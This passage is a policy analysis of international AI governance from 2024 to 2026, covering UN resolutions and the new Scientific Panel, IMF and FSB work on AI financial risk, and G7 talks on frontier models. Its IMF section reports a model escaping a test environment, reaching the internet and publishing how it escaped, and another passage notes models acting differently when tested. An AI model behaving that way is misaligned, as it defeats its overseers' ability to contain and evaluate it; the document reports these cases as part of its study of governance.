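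*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, based its best argument for a UN role on a count of which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD's principles and the Hiroshima Process. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power and data, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The training centres, the fund and the data framework concern access to AI. The panel and the dialogue are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The panel was to issue special reports when new risks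 emerged, and in the dialogue governments would voluntarily share AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" their agencies' capacity to respond. The Advisory Body also suggested that the dialogue discuss early on how different countries set risk thresholds for AI.

They gave several reasons for not proposing an agency. They wrote that the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far" in their consultations, and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. They wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. Some people they met expected boundless benefits from AI, while others feared extinction. They could not say who was right, so they concentrated on nearer-term opportunities and risks. They also thought the nuclear model fitted AI poorly.

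They did describe what might change their minds. One possible threshold was "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed", meaning loss of control. Others were the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

This is the weakest part of the report. The members acknowledged that AI moves so fast that "waiting for a threat to emerge" could make any response too late, but they still recommended waiting while scientists kept watch. They did not say how anyone would measure the thresholds or who would declare that AI had crossed one. If an uncontainable system looked likely one March, the panel might report it in July, and governments would only then start to negotiate an agency, which usually takes years. The members would probably have answered, correctly,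 that nobody was offering them an agency in 2024.

### Two resolutions and a compact

While the Advisory Body was working, the United States and China each led a resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that the US resolution, 78/265, passed without a vote on 21 March 2024 with the backing of more than 120 other states. The Chinese resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), had over 140 sponsors and was adopted as resolution 78/311 on 1 July. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their help, called their resolution "more general" and said that his own was about "capacity building", the UN's term for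 helping countries to acquire skills, equipment and institutions.

The American resolution contains more on safety. It encourages governments to promote testing and risk reduction before deployment, and to let users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents afterwards. It also calls on them to stop using any system that is impossible to operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution has no comparable list and mainly requests training, joint laboratories, finance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms".

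Both texts contain a sentence, in nearly the same words, warning about the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI. The American version goes on to list many harms, ending with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", while the Chinese version stops at "potential risks and challenges". China's text also has a clause on a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The American government was then restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and on the day of adoption Fu complained about a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese technology, so the clause was very likely aimed at such measures.

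Each government supported the other's resolution, which would have been much harder to arrange two years later. But the texts were easy to agree on because they required so little. Neither mentions biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

In September 2024, the month of the Advisory Body's report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not binding either, but it is more definite than the two resolutions because governments agreed in it to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance (paragraph 56, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*). They left the size, powers and budget of both to later negotiations.

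### Military AI stays outside

All these texts exclude military AI. Resolution 78/265 defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as civilian ones. China's resolution "does not touch" military uses. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments made commitments only "in the non-military domain".

The exclusion of military AI grew stricter as diplomats negotiated the new bodies in 2025. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" described only the Compact. In the third revision, negotiators applied it to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on" civilian AI. The fourth, dated 17 July, also confined the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The final resolution kept that wording, so the experts could not choose to examine military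 systems.

This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. If a company sells a model to a hospital and an air force, the Panel can assess the chance that a criminal steals it and uses it to attack power stations. It cannot assess what the air force does with the model, or the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. A system that got out of control in a military laboratory would presumably also be excluded, at least until it reached civilian networks.

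Governments discuss military AI elsewhere in the UN. A group of government experts in Geneva has worked on autonomous weapons for over a decade, and in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain. Neither had led to binding rules by the time the Panel was created. Keeping military AI separate probably made agreement on the civilian bodies possible, since few governments with advanced armed forces would want foreign scientists assessing their weapons.

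### Resolution 79/325

Diplomats began consultations on the two bodies on 17 January 2025 and had a first full draft by 19 March, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks. By June there were "serious concerns" about whether the bodies would be transparent and effective, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) from Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights online. On 26 August the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

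The text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It lays down how the Scientific Panel gets its 40 members:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications from anyone.
2. Candidates disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.
3. The Secretary-General picks 40 names for their expertise, with a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, and gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees.
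4. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not serve. Employees of AI companies may serve if they disclose their employment. The nationality limit means that Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four seats, although companies in their two countries make nearly all the most capable models. This helps persuade other governments that the Panel is not a great-power project, but it also means that most members must come from countries with no frontier developer and may know less about what happens inside one.

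The Panel produces one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes when it thinks they are needed. It elects two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who may update the Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may report that some models behave differently when they detect a test, and that safety tests are therefore less reliable than they look, but it may not tell governments to forbid the release of such models. It can presumably set out the evidence on how well existing laws work, as long as it leaves the choice to governments.

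The Panel is also limited to synthesising and analysing "existing research", which matters at least as much. The Assembly gave it no laboratory and no right to demand information from companies or inspect their models. Much of the best evidence on loss of control comes from developers' internal tests, so the Panel depends on what those companies choose to publish or tell it. The reports that companies filed under the Hiroshima Process suggest that what they disclose will often be too general to check.

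The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend. The resolution lists seven subjects: safe, secure and trustworthy systems; capacity gaps; social effects; compatibility between national rules; human rights; human oversight; and open-source models. Catastrophic risk could come up under safe systems or human oversight, but no item requires anyone to raise it.

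The Dialogue can produce, at most, a list of priorities that every government accepts. After a meeting, the two chairs, again one from each group of countries, write their own summary, which governments need not agree on and which commits nobody. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* calls the Dialogue "a discussion forum". The second meeting can go somewhat further, because its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

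The Assembly weakened several of the Advisory Body's ideas on the way.

| | Advisory Body's proposal, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 30 to 50 members, for an initial 3 to 5 years | 40 members, for 3 years |
| Panel's reports | One a year, quarterly digests on AI for development, special reports on new risks | One a year, with thematic briefs if needed |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
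| Sharing of serious AI incidents | A stated purpose of the dialogue | Not mentioned |
| Staff and money | A new AI office in the Secretariat | Existing staff and resources, plus voluntary donations |

The loss of the clause on incidents is the most regrettable. A government whose agencies had struggled to contain an AI agent could still describe the case to the Dialogue, but nobody will expect it to. The Panel's reliance on voluntary gifts is also a weakness, because a donor can stop giving after a report it dislikes. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the Panel's first report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private foundation. Disclosing these gifts is better than keeping them secret, but it doesn't stop donors from withdrawing.

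### September 2025: red lines and an American refusal

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses to prohibit, and to enforce the ban robustly. Suggested examples included systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons.

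The G7's code of conduct lets the developer judge whether the risk from a model that might copy itself is reasonable, whereas a red line would forbid releasing such a model whatever its benefits. The Advisory Body had pointed to precedents in biology, where scientists in the 1970s in effect ruled out certain gene-splicing experiments because nobody could guarantee containment.

A ban is attractive because rivals might accept one on a few outcomes that they all fear, even if they disagree about everything else. However, it would be hard to define what is banned and to verify compliance. Almost everyone opposes AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen, but a model that answers questions about virology helps them a little, and negotiators would have to decide how much help is too much. Each government would also need a way to tell whether another country's laboratory had broken the ban. No such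 agreement existed in early December 2026.

Two days after the call, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025) is the transcript. The invited speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed the call and who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific review that 30 countries support. Bengio told the Council that on current trends some systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He said scientists still did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people, so AI might one day "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and governments should plan for that even if the probability was small. He also said that countries that did not trust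 one another would need technical ways to verify any agreement, in both software and hardware, before they could rely on it.

Guterres had other priorities, which Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* lists as human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, truthful information in conflicts and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. He again asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control, to be agreed by 2026. Other speakers raised a wide range of issues. The United Nations' summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, records that Pakistan's defence minister spoke about autonomous munitions in that year's conflict with India, and Somalia's president about "digital colonialism".

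*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, as totally rejecting any attempt by international organisations to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also listed a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. The UN's press summary reports him as rejecting centralised control "in" global governance, which would leave room for looser cooperation. Klare's wording, with "and", leaves no such room and better fits what the Americans did five months later.

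The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, pointed out how far this was from the American position less than a year earlier, when the United States hosted the Council's second formal debate on AI. Russia had a different objection, that the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere in the UN. China's vice-minister asked for a consensus on global AI governance. With two permanent members against a role for the Council, there was no prospect of a binding decision, and the meeting ended without one. Stimson's analysts thought the Council would first have to decide which AI problems were its business. They saw more promise in Slovenia's suggestion of regular briefings, which would at least keep members informed without requiring agreement on rules.

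The next day, 25 September, ministers launched the Global Dialogue at an informal meeting. They discussed economic, social and scientific questions, but Klare noted that they left out military AI.

### The vote on the Panel's members

Guterres chose his 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly considered the list on 12 February 2026. Normally it would have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The list passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

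The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the objections of the United States and Ukraine. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, helped to manage a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one nominee without opposing all 40.

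America's allies did not follow it. Newsday reported that the Assembly had approved the Panel "overwhelmingly", and Cyprus welcomed the appointments on behalf of the European Union and fifteen other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The United Kingdom asked the Panel to publish its rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements among members. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran also spoke up for developing countries. If the Panel follows that advice too closely, its single yearly report will have less room for catastrophic risk.

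The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the American objection makes more sense if the United States sees the Panel as a first step towards regulation, which is what some of the Panel's supporters hope it will be. The United States had let resolution 79/325 through in August 2025 without asking for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that it demanded a vote on another resolution at the same meeting and was the only country to oppose it. So either the American position on the Panel hardened over the autumn or Washington had paid little attention before.

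### Is the design too weak?

Defenders of these bodies argue that governments will not agree on what to do about AI until they agree on the facts. Most governments cannot test a frontier model and hear about its dangers mainly from the companies that sell it. A panel with members from every region can tell them what researchers know, and they have less reason to suspect it of serving Washington, Beijing or Google. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* calls the resolution a "timely and substantive step", given how rare consensus had become, but says its success depends on independence, resources and inclusion.

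The Panel's weak mandate also protects its independence. Governments would probably have demanded more control over its report if it could recommend policies. They approve the IPCC's best-known summaries line by line and sometimes weaken them. Under Resolution 79/325, governments may comment on the Panel's work, but its 40 members decide what goes into the report. On a subject like loss of control, which the leading AI power dismisses as a concern, a blunt and independent description of the evidence could be worth more than a negotiated recommendation.

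The design has been criticised as toothless, and that description is accurate. No company has to give the Panel anything, and no government has to respond to it. The Advisory Body had complained that compliance with AI rules "often rests on voluntarism", but the bodies it proposed also depend on voluntary cooperation. It had found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. The Panel and the Dialogue do a good deal to improve representation, since the 118 countries left out elsewhere can now take part, but they do very little about implementation, which matters most if a developer is about to release something dangerous.

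Even so light a design has been slow to produce results. Seventeen months passed between the Advisory Body's report and the appointment of the Panel, which did not publish its first, preliminary findings until July 2026. In the same period, AI agents went from a curiosity to an everyday product. The climate precedent is also only partly encouraging, because shared evidence makes agreement easier but does not remove the cost of acting on it. The IPCC has convinced most governments that human activity is warming the climate, yet global emissions have risen in most years since it was founded in 1988.

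Although Fudan University's assessment of the Panel is favorable, it describes companies' own assessments as "far from enough" once agents act in the real world, and recommends independent testing and a common channel for reporting incidents. The General Assembly could recommend both, but a body with enforcement powers would need a treaty, which the United States could decline to join, or a Security Council decision, which it could veto.

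Governments may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms, when they review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. That is before the Panel members' appointments end in February 2029. The United States has no veto over the outcome, though other governments cannot make it share what its companies know.

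## 2024 to 2026: the IMF treats AI as an economic and financial risk

### Counting exposed jobs

The IMF's mandate already covered the economic effects of AI, so it needed no resolution to start work, and its economists began with jobs. In January 2024, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI could affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies. Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, was still quoting both figures in October 2026.

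An exposed job is not necessarily a doomed one. The researchers scored every occupation on two measures, exposure and complementarity. Exposure is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities that an occupation requires. To measure it they borrowed an index from other economists, who had asked people to rate how closely applications such as language modelling and image recognition relate to human abilities such as memory and manual dexterity. Those economists combined the ratings with American data on how much each occupation depends on each ability:

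exposure of an occupation = sum of (weight of each ability × AI's relevance to it) ÷ sum of the weights

An occupation that scores above the median counts as exposed.

Complementarity is the potential for AI to help the worker rather than take over the work. It depends on factors such as how serious an error would be, whether the worker is responsible for other people's safety and how long the training takes. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed to AI because they work mostly with text. But judges score high on complementarity, since few societies would let a machine pass sentence unsupervised, while clerks score low.

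In advanced economies, 27 percent of all jobs are exposed to AI but highly complementary to it, and stand to gain, while 33 percent are exposed with low complementarity and could lose. In low-income countries only 26 percent of jobs are exposed, because fewer people work in offices. Those countries face less disruption at first but also have less to gain.

These numbers are less informative about 2026 than their continued use suggests. The method compares occupations with the median, so however capable AI becomes, it only ranks them against one another and does not show how much of any job a machine can do. The ratings of AI's abilities also predate ChatGPT and agents that work unsupervised for a day. A judge's protection depends on what societies choose to allow, which can change.

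Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, wrote that AI had not yet had an apparent impact on the job market as a whole, but that in Asia and the Pacific employers' demand for workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 10 percent. She also thought AI might add half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would leave the world economy about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise be. The Fund usually treats AI this way, as a large economic change that creates winners and losers and that good policy can manage.

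### The AI Preparedness Index

In June 2024 the Fund published a dashboard of its AI Preparedness Index, which ranks 174 economies by how ready they are to adopt AI. The index has four components: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. IMF staff score each component from 0 to 1 by averaging a set of indicators, then take the simple average of the four scores. The data come from bodies such as the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and the World Economic Forum.

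India shows how this works. Khan Global Studies, an Indian tutoring company, lists the country's component scores after the division by four, as 0.11, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15. Multiplied back up, they are roughly 0.44 for digital infrastructure, 0.48 for human capital, 0.44 for innovation and 0.60 for regulation:

(0.44 + 0.48 + 0.44 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = 0.49

That put India 72nd, according to NDTV, while Singapore came first with 0.80 and the United States scored 0.77. If India raised its digital infrastructure score to the American level of about 0.72 and changed nothing else, its total would rise by 0.07, to 0.56.

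China came 31st, with a score of 0.63, although its companies make most of the best models outside the United States. The ranking is reasonable because the index measures whether a whole economy can put AI to use, not whether a government could test a frontier model, notice that one had escaped or keep the banks open afterwards. The regulation component covers the general quality of a country's laws and institutions. A high score could even go with greater danger, since an economy that runs everything on shared digital systems has more for an attacker to break.

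### Four routes to a financial crisis

The Fund's work on financial stability comes closer to addressing severe risk. In the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024), staff expected AI to improve risk management and make markets more liquid. They also expected it to make markets faster and more volatile under stress, to make investment funds harder to monitor, and to leave finance dependent on a few AI suppliers. They thought existing rules already covered many of these risks.

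The danger in trading is that many investors will do the same thing at once. Suppose a hundred funds use models trained on similar data, and all the models respond to the same news by selling. Prices fall, funds that bought with borrowed money must sell more to repay lenders, and the models react to the further fall within seconds. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, urged central banks to find out where such synchronised strategies could make the prices of different assets move together. This is hard to do from outside, because two funds can follow similar strategies without knowing it.

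Reliance on a few suppliers has a similar effect. Banks rent computing power from the same cloud companies and run much of the same software, so one failure can hit many of them together. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent breakdowns, one in the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023 and one in the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025. Both disrupted core markets without a sophisticated attack.

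A fall in AI share prices could do wider damage because AI companies finance one another. For example, a cloud company might invest 10 billion dollars in an AI laboratory, which promises to buy 15 billion dollars' worth of computing from it. The cloud company can then show investors a large future income and borrow more easily. If the laboratory then fails to attract customers, the cloud company loses both its investment and the promised income.

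*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises a review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about 300 billion dollars of equity and 650 billion of debt in exchange for 1.4 trillion in promised revenue, or nearly 1.50 dollars promised for each dollar received. According to Georgieva, the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. In the Fund's adverse scenario, which is not specific to AI, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets, up from 18 percent a year earlier, would end up with less capital than regulators require.

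The last route is cyberattack. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70 percent of cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. In 2021 the share was less than half that, and makers typically had close to 300 days. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues argue that AI mainly increases the scale of attacks by helping attackers find flaws in widely used software and strike many targets at once with existing methods.

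The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how disrupted payments could lead to a loss of confidence and then to forced asset sales. For example, if customers of several banks cannot see their balances on the same morning, they will try to withdraw their money from other banks too, and banks that need cash quickly will sell assets at whatever price they can get. According to the paper, two protections will probably erode quickly: the most dangerous models were not yet widely available, and the specialised software that banks keep private is harder to attack than open-source code.

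Only the cyber route has much to do with catastrophic risk as defined here. The other three could cause a deep recession, but governments know roughly how to recover from one. A long failure of payments across many countries would be different, because people need payments to buy food and fuel. The Fund's economists consider only the financial damage and do not estimate deaths.

### The warnings of 2026

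The Fund had worried about cyberattacks for years, but it became much more alarmed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from public release because of its hacking abilities. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues devote a box to the model. Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that was 27 years old. It also escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet, sent a researcher an unsolicited email and, without instruction, published details of how it had escaped. Its hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training.

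The Fund held its spring meetings that same month, when war in the Middle East had already shaken markets. Georgieva warned in April that the global financial system was not ready for cyber threats from AI, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). By June she was blunter, and *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that such models "can be used to destroy the financial system" and that Mythos was "just the beginning". She treated the bursting of an AI bubble as a separate risk, with a low probability but a very high impact.

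The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also treated AI as a financial risk. The G20 created it after the 2008 crisis, and it brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with the IMF and other international bodies. It coordinates its members' policies but cannot force them to comply. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. In October 2025 the FSB sent the G20 a report on how to monitor the financial sector's use of AI. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2025) introduced the report, along with papers on payments and the implementation of reforms.

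Bailey gave AI much more attention in the letter he sent ministers before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August 2026. His previous two letters had concentrated on the Middle East and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes his warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". Cyber risk was the most immediate concern. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) explains that Bailey wanted banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", or empty machines. He also told firms to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

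Most of this is typical of a banking watchdog, but Bailey also asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority" (FSB, 2026), a request that concerns AI developers rather than banks. Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers wrote that he also said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. The FSB could not supply one, and promised only to consider what it could do within its mandate and expertise.

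The FSB could advise the users of AI. In June it had published draft "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. The final version, which was to be a product of the American G20 presidency according to *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (RegTech Analyst, 2026), came out in October. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that safe adoption would remain an important subject for the FSB in 2027. This focus suited the American government, which opposed central control of AI but wanted companies to use it. A bank that follows the practices may run its own systems more safely, but it is still exposed to attacks that use someone else's model.

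The disagreement over risk became public at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok that month. Georgieva said that without safeguards the risks of AI might exceed its opportunities, and compared the technology to Formula One cars racing with no barriers to protect the crowd. Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to opportunities such as AI. The United States also wanted the Fund's steering committee to call the technology "super intelligence", but Germany's finance minister said he would go on calling it artificial intelligence. AsiaOne reported these exchanges in *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

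Despite her warnings, Georgieva thought industry self-regulation was appropriate, with input from society and from the countries with the largest AI sectors, because governments were badly placed to oversee something that changed so fast. On the same panel, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for firmer rules. He said that testing and disclosure should not be completely voluntary, and that he would favour regulation by the countries that produce AI. Bailey told bankers that he had become more optimistic about countries agreeing on standards for testing AI.

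### What the Fund's tools could do in an AI crisis

In a hypothetical crisis, an AI agent exploits a flaw in software used by banks in thirty countries, either at a criminal's direction or on its own. Payments stop for a week, some account records are corrupted and investors abandon AI shares. The IMF has five tools relevant to such a crisis, but most would be useful only before or after it.

IMF staff review most member countries about once a year. They could use these reviews to ask whether a government has a backup payment system, enough room in its budget for a rescue and a plan for a sudden fall in tax revenue. In the United States, they could ask how much of the financial system depends on loans to AI companies. They could not inspect an AI laboratory or require the government to inspect one.

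Financial sector assessments go deeper, with the Fund's specialists examining banks, markets and regulators and running stress tests that show which banks would fail under given losses. The tests could also cover the loss of a major cloud provider or a week without payments. Members with the most important financial sectors must accept an assessment every five or ten years, depending on the sector's size and links abroad. But developers replace their best models within months, so an assessment could describe defences against systems that attackers no longer use. Stress tests also cover only the scenarios that someone has thought of.

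Twice a year, IMF staff combine data from all member countries in the Fund's global reports. They can show how losses in one country would reach another, which no single finance ministry can easily do. Putting 14 circular deals in one table also makes them look more worrying than they do in separate company announcements. The same economists could publish a scenario in which nobody can stop an AI agent, and estimate its costs. They would have to rely on others for the scenario's probability, and no government or company would be obliged to act on the result.

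Training matters most to poorer members, which may have only a handful of supervisors for banks' computer security. The Fund can teach them to test defences and run crisis exercises, but it cannot give them the best defensive AI, because developers decide who gets access. Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws, and Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues worry that access will remain concentrated in a few places and institutions. Repairs also cost money, as Georgieva pointed out in June, and indebted governments have little to spare.

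Emergency loans are the only tool that would bring new resources during the crisis. The Fund can pay them out quickly and without a full reform programme, as it did for dozens of countries during the 2020 pandemic. A government could use the money to import food and medicine or to support its banks. In her October article, Georgieva offers financial support "within our core macroeconomic mandate", which would cover this case. The money could not restore the corrupted records or switch off the agent. The Fund can also lend only about 1 trillion dollars in all, less than the revenue promised in those 14 deals.

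### Does the Fund have a role in catastrophic risk?

The Fund has not addressed human extinction from AI, and it has treated loss of control only as a complication of cyber risk. It comes closest in a box on Mythos, where Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues describe the escape under the heading "Containment Failure" but draw lessons about hacking ability, outdated tests and the resilience of banks. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite a 2024 FSB warning that misaligned or badly governed AI could harm financial stability without anyone intending it. They do not ask what would happen if such a system resisted correction or spread beyond finance. The paper carries the usual notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of the Fund.

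The IMF should arguably do more. Nearly every state, including China, is a member, and IMF staff regularly talk to the finance ministries that decide what other departments may spend. An AI safety institute or a backup payment system needs a budget, and a finance minister who has ignored a computer scientist's warning may listen to an economist's estimate of losses. The IMF also has data on debts and cross-border investments that the UN's Scientific Panel lacks.

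The IMF has already widened its work beyond what its founders had in mind. In 2022 it created a trust that lends to vulnerable countries to help them deal with long-term dangers, including climate change and pandemics. Supporters of a wider role could ask for something similar to help countries prepare for AI shocks. They could also argue that preventing an AI catastrophe falls within the existing mandate, because a catastrophe would wreck the economy too.

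The reasoning in that last step is too broad. It would also justify having the IMF inspect nuclear missiles, because nuclear war would wreck the economy too. The IMF's mandate lets it study the economic consequences of a dangerous technology but not set safety standards for it, and it lacks the staff to set them. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues sensibly relied on Anthropic's own documents and on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute for their information about Mythos, but this leaves the Fund as dependent on developers' disclosures as the Scientific Panel is.

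The Fund's harder problem is its limited leverage over AI developers. A loan condition could require a borrower to strengthen its banks' defences, but the borrower is unlikely to be training a frontier model. A formal duty on AI safety would need American consent. Browne complained in Bangkok even about warnings of economic risk, where the Fund's mandate is clearest, so a proposal to police AI laboratories would meet far stronger resistance.

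The Fund could take on a more modest role without an amendment. It could ask the Scientific Panel or national AI institutes for a plausible account of a loss-of-control incident, estimate the effects on payments, trade and public finances, and discuss the results with each member in its yearly review. This would give finance ministers a reason to care whether others make AI models safer, though it would not make any model safer itself. The Fund already does the same kind of work for wars and pandemics.

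## June to November 2026: the G7 takes up the dangers of frontier models

### The June ban on foreign users

The US government had the power to block access to models like Mythos, which the IMF could only warn about. On Friday 12 June 2026 it barred all non-Americans from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, and that the government cited an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly check their nationalities. Bitter notes that customers got no advance notice.

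It is unclear to what extent fear of the models' abilities motivated the order. Donald Trump was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and The National reports that he called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media. Uljan Sharka of the Italian developer Domyn did not blame Trump, because Anthropic had so strongly emphasized its models' ability to find software flaws. A ban on foreigners makes more sense as a precaution against espionage and foreign hackers than against loss of control, since an escaped agent is just as dangerous if an American started it.

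The other G7 governments worried mainly about being cut off. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the episode showed how Europe or Canada could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told reporters on his way to the G7 summit that countries needed to "build out and diversify". Earlier that month his government had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

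Someone has to be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, and the government got two frontier models withdrawn worldwide on the day it gave the order. That is reassuring for anyone worried about catastrophe. But the government acted alone and did not explain the danger, so its allies could not judge whether the threat was real or when it had passed.

### What the leaders discussed at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. Wars in Iran and Ukraine took up most of their time, but on the last day they had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also attended, five days after his company had shut off its best models. According to Bitter, the heads of these companies had never joined a working session with G7 leaders before. France also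 invited an AI company from every other G7 country, which Bitter takes as a sign that those governments did not want to depend on American technology.

The Europeans wanted access to advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europe and the United States already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems, so both would benefit from letting Europeans use the best models safely. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved foreign countries or companies could use them.

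If the Bank of France became a trusted partner, for example, its engineers could use Mythos 5 to search for flaws in the software that French banks run. The banks could then repair the flaws before criminals found them with a later model. But a list of unrepaired flaws would be just as useful to an attacker, so Washington would have to decide who qualified, how partners should guard their access, and when to withdraw it. Diplomats described the talks as "delicate and evolving", and the leaders did not adopt a scheme. Even a good scheme would have dealt only with misuse, because wider access does not make a model easier to control.

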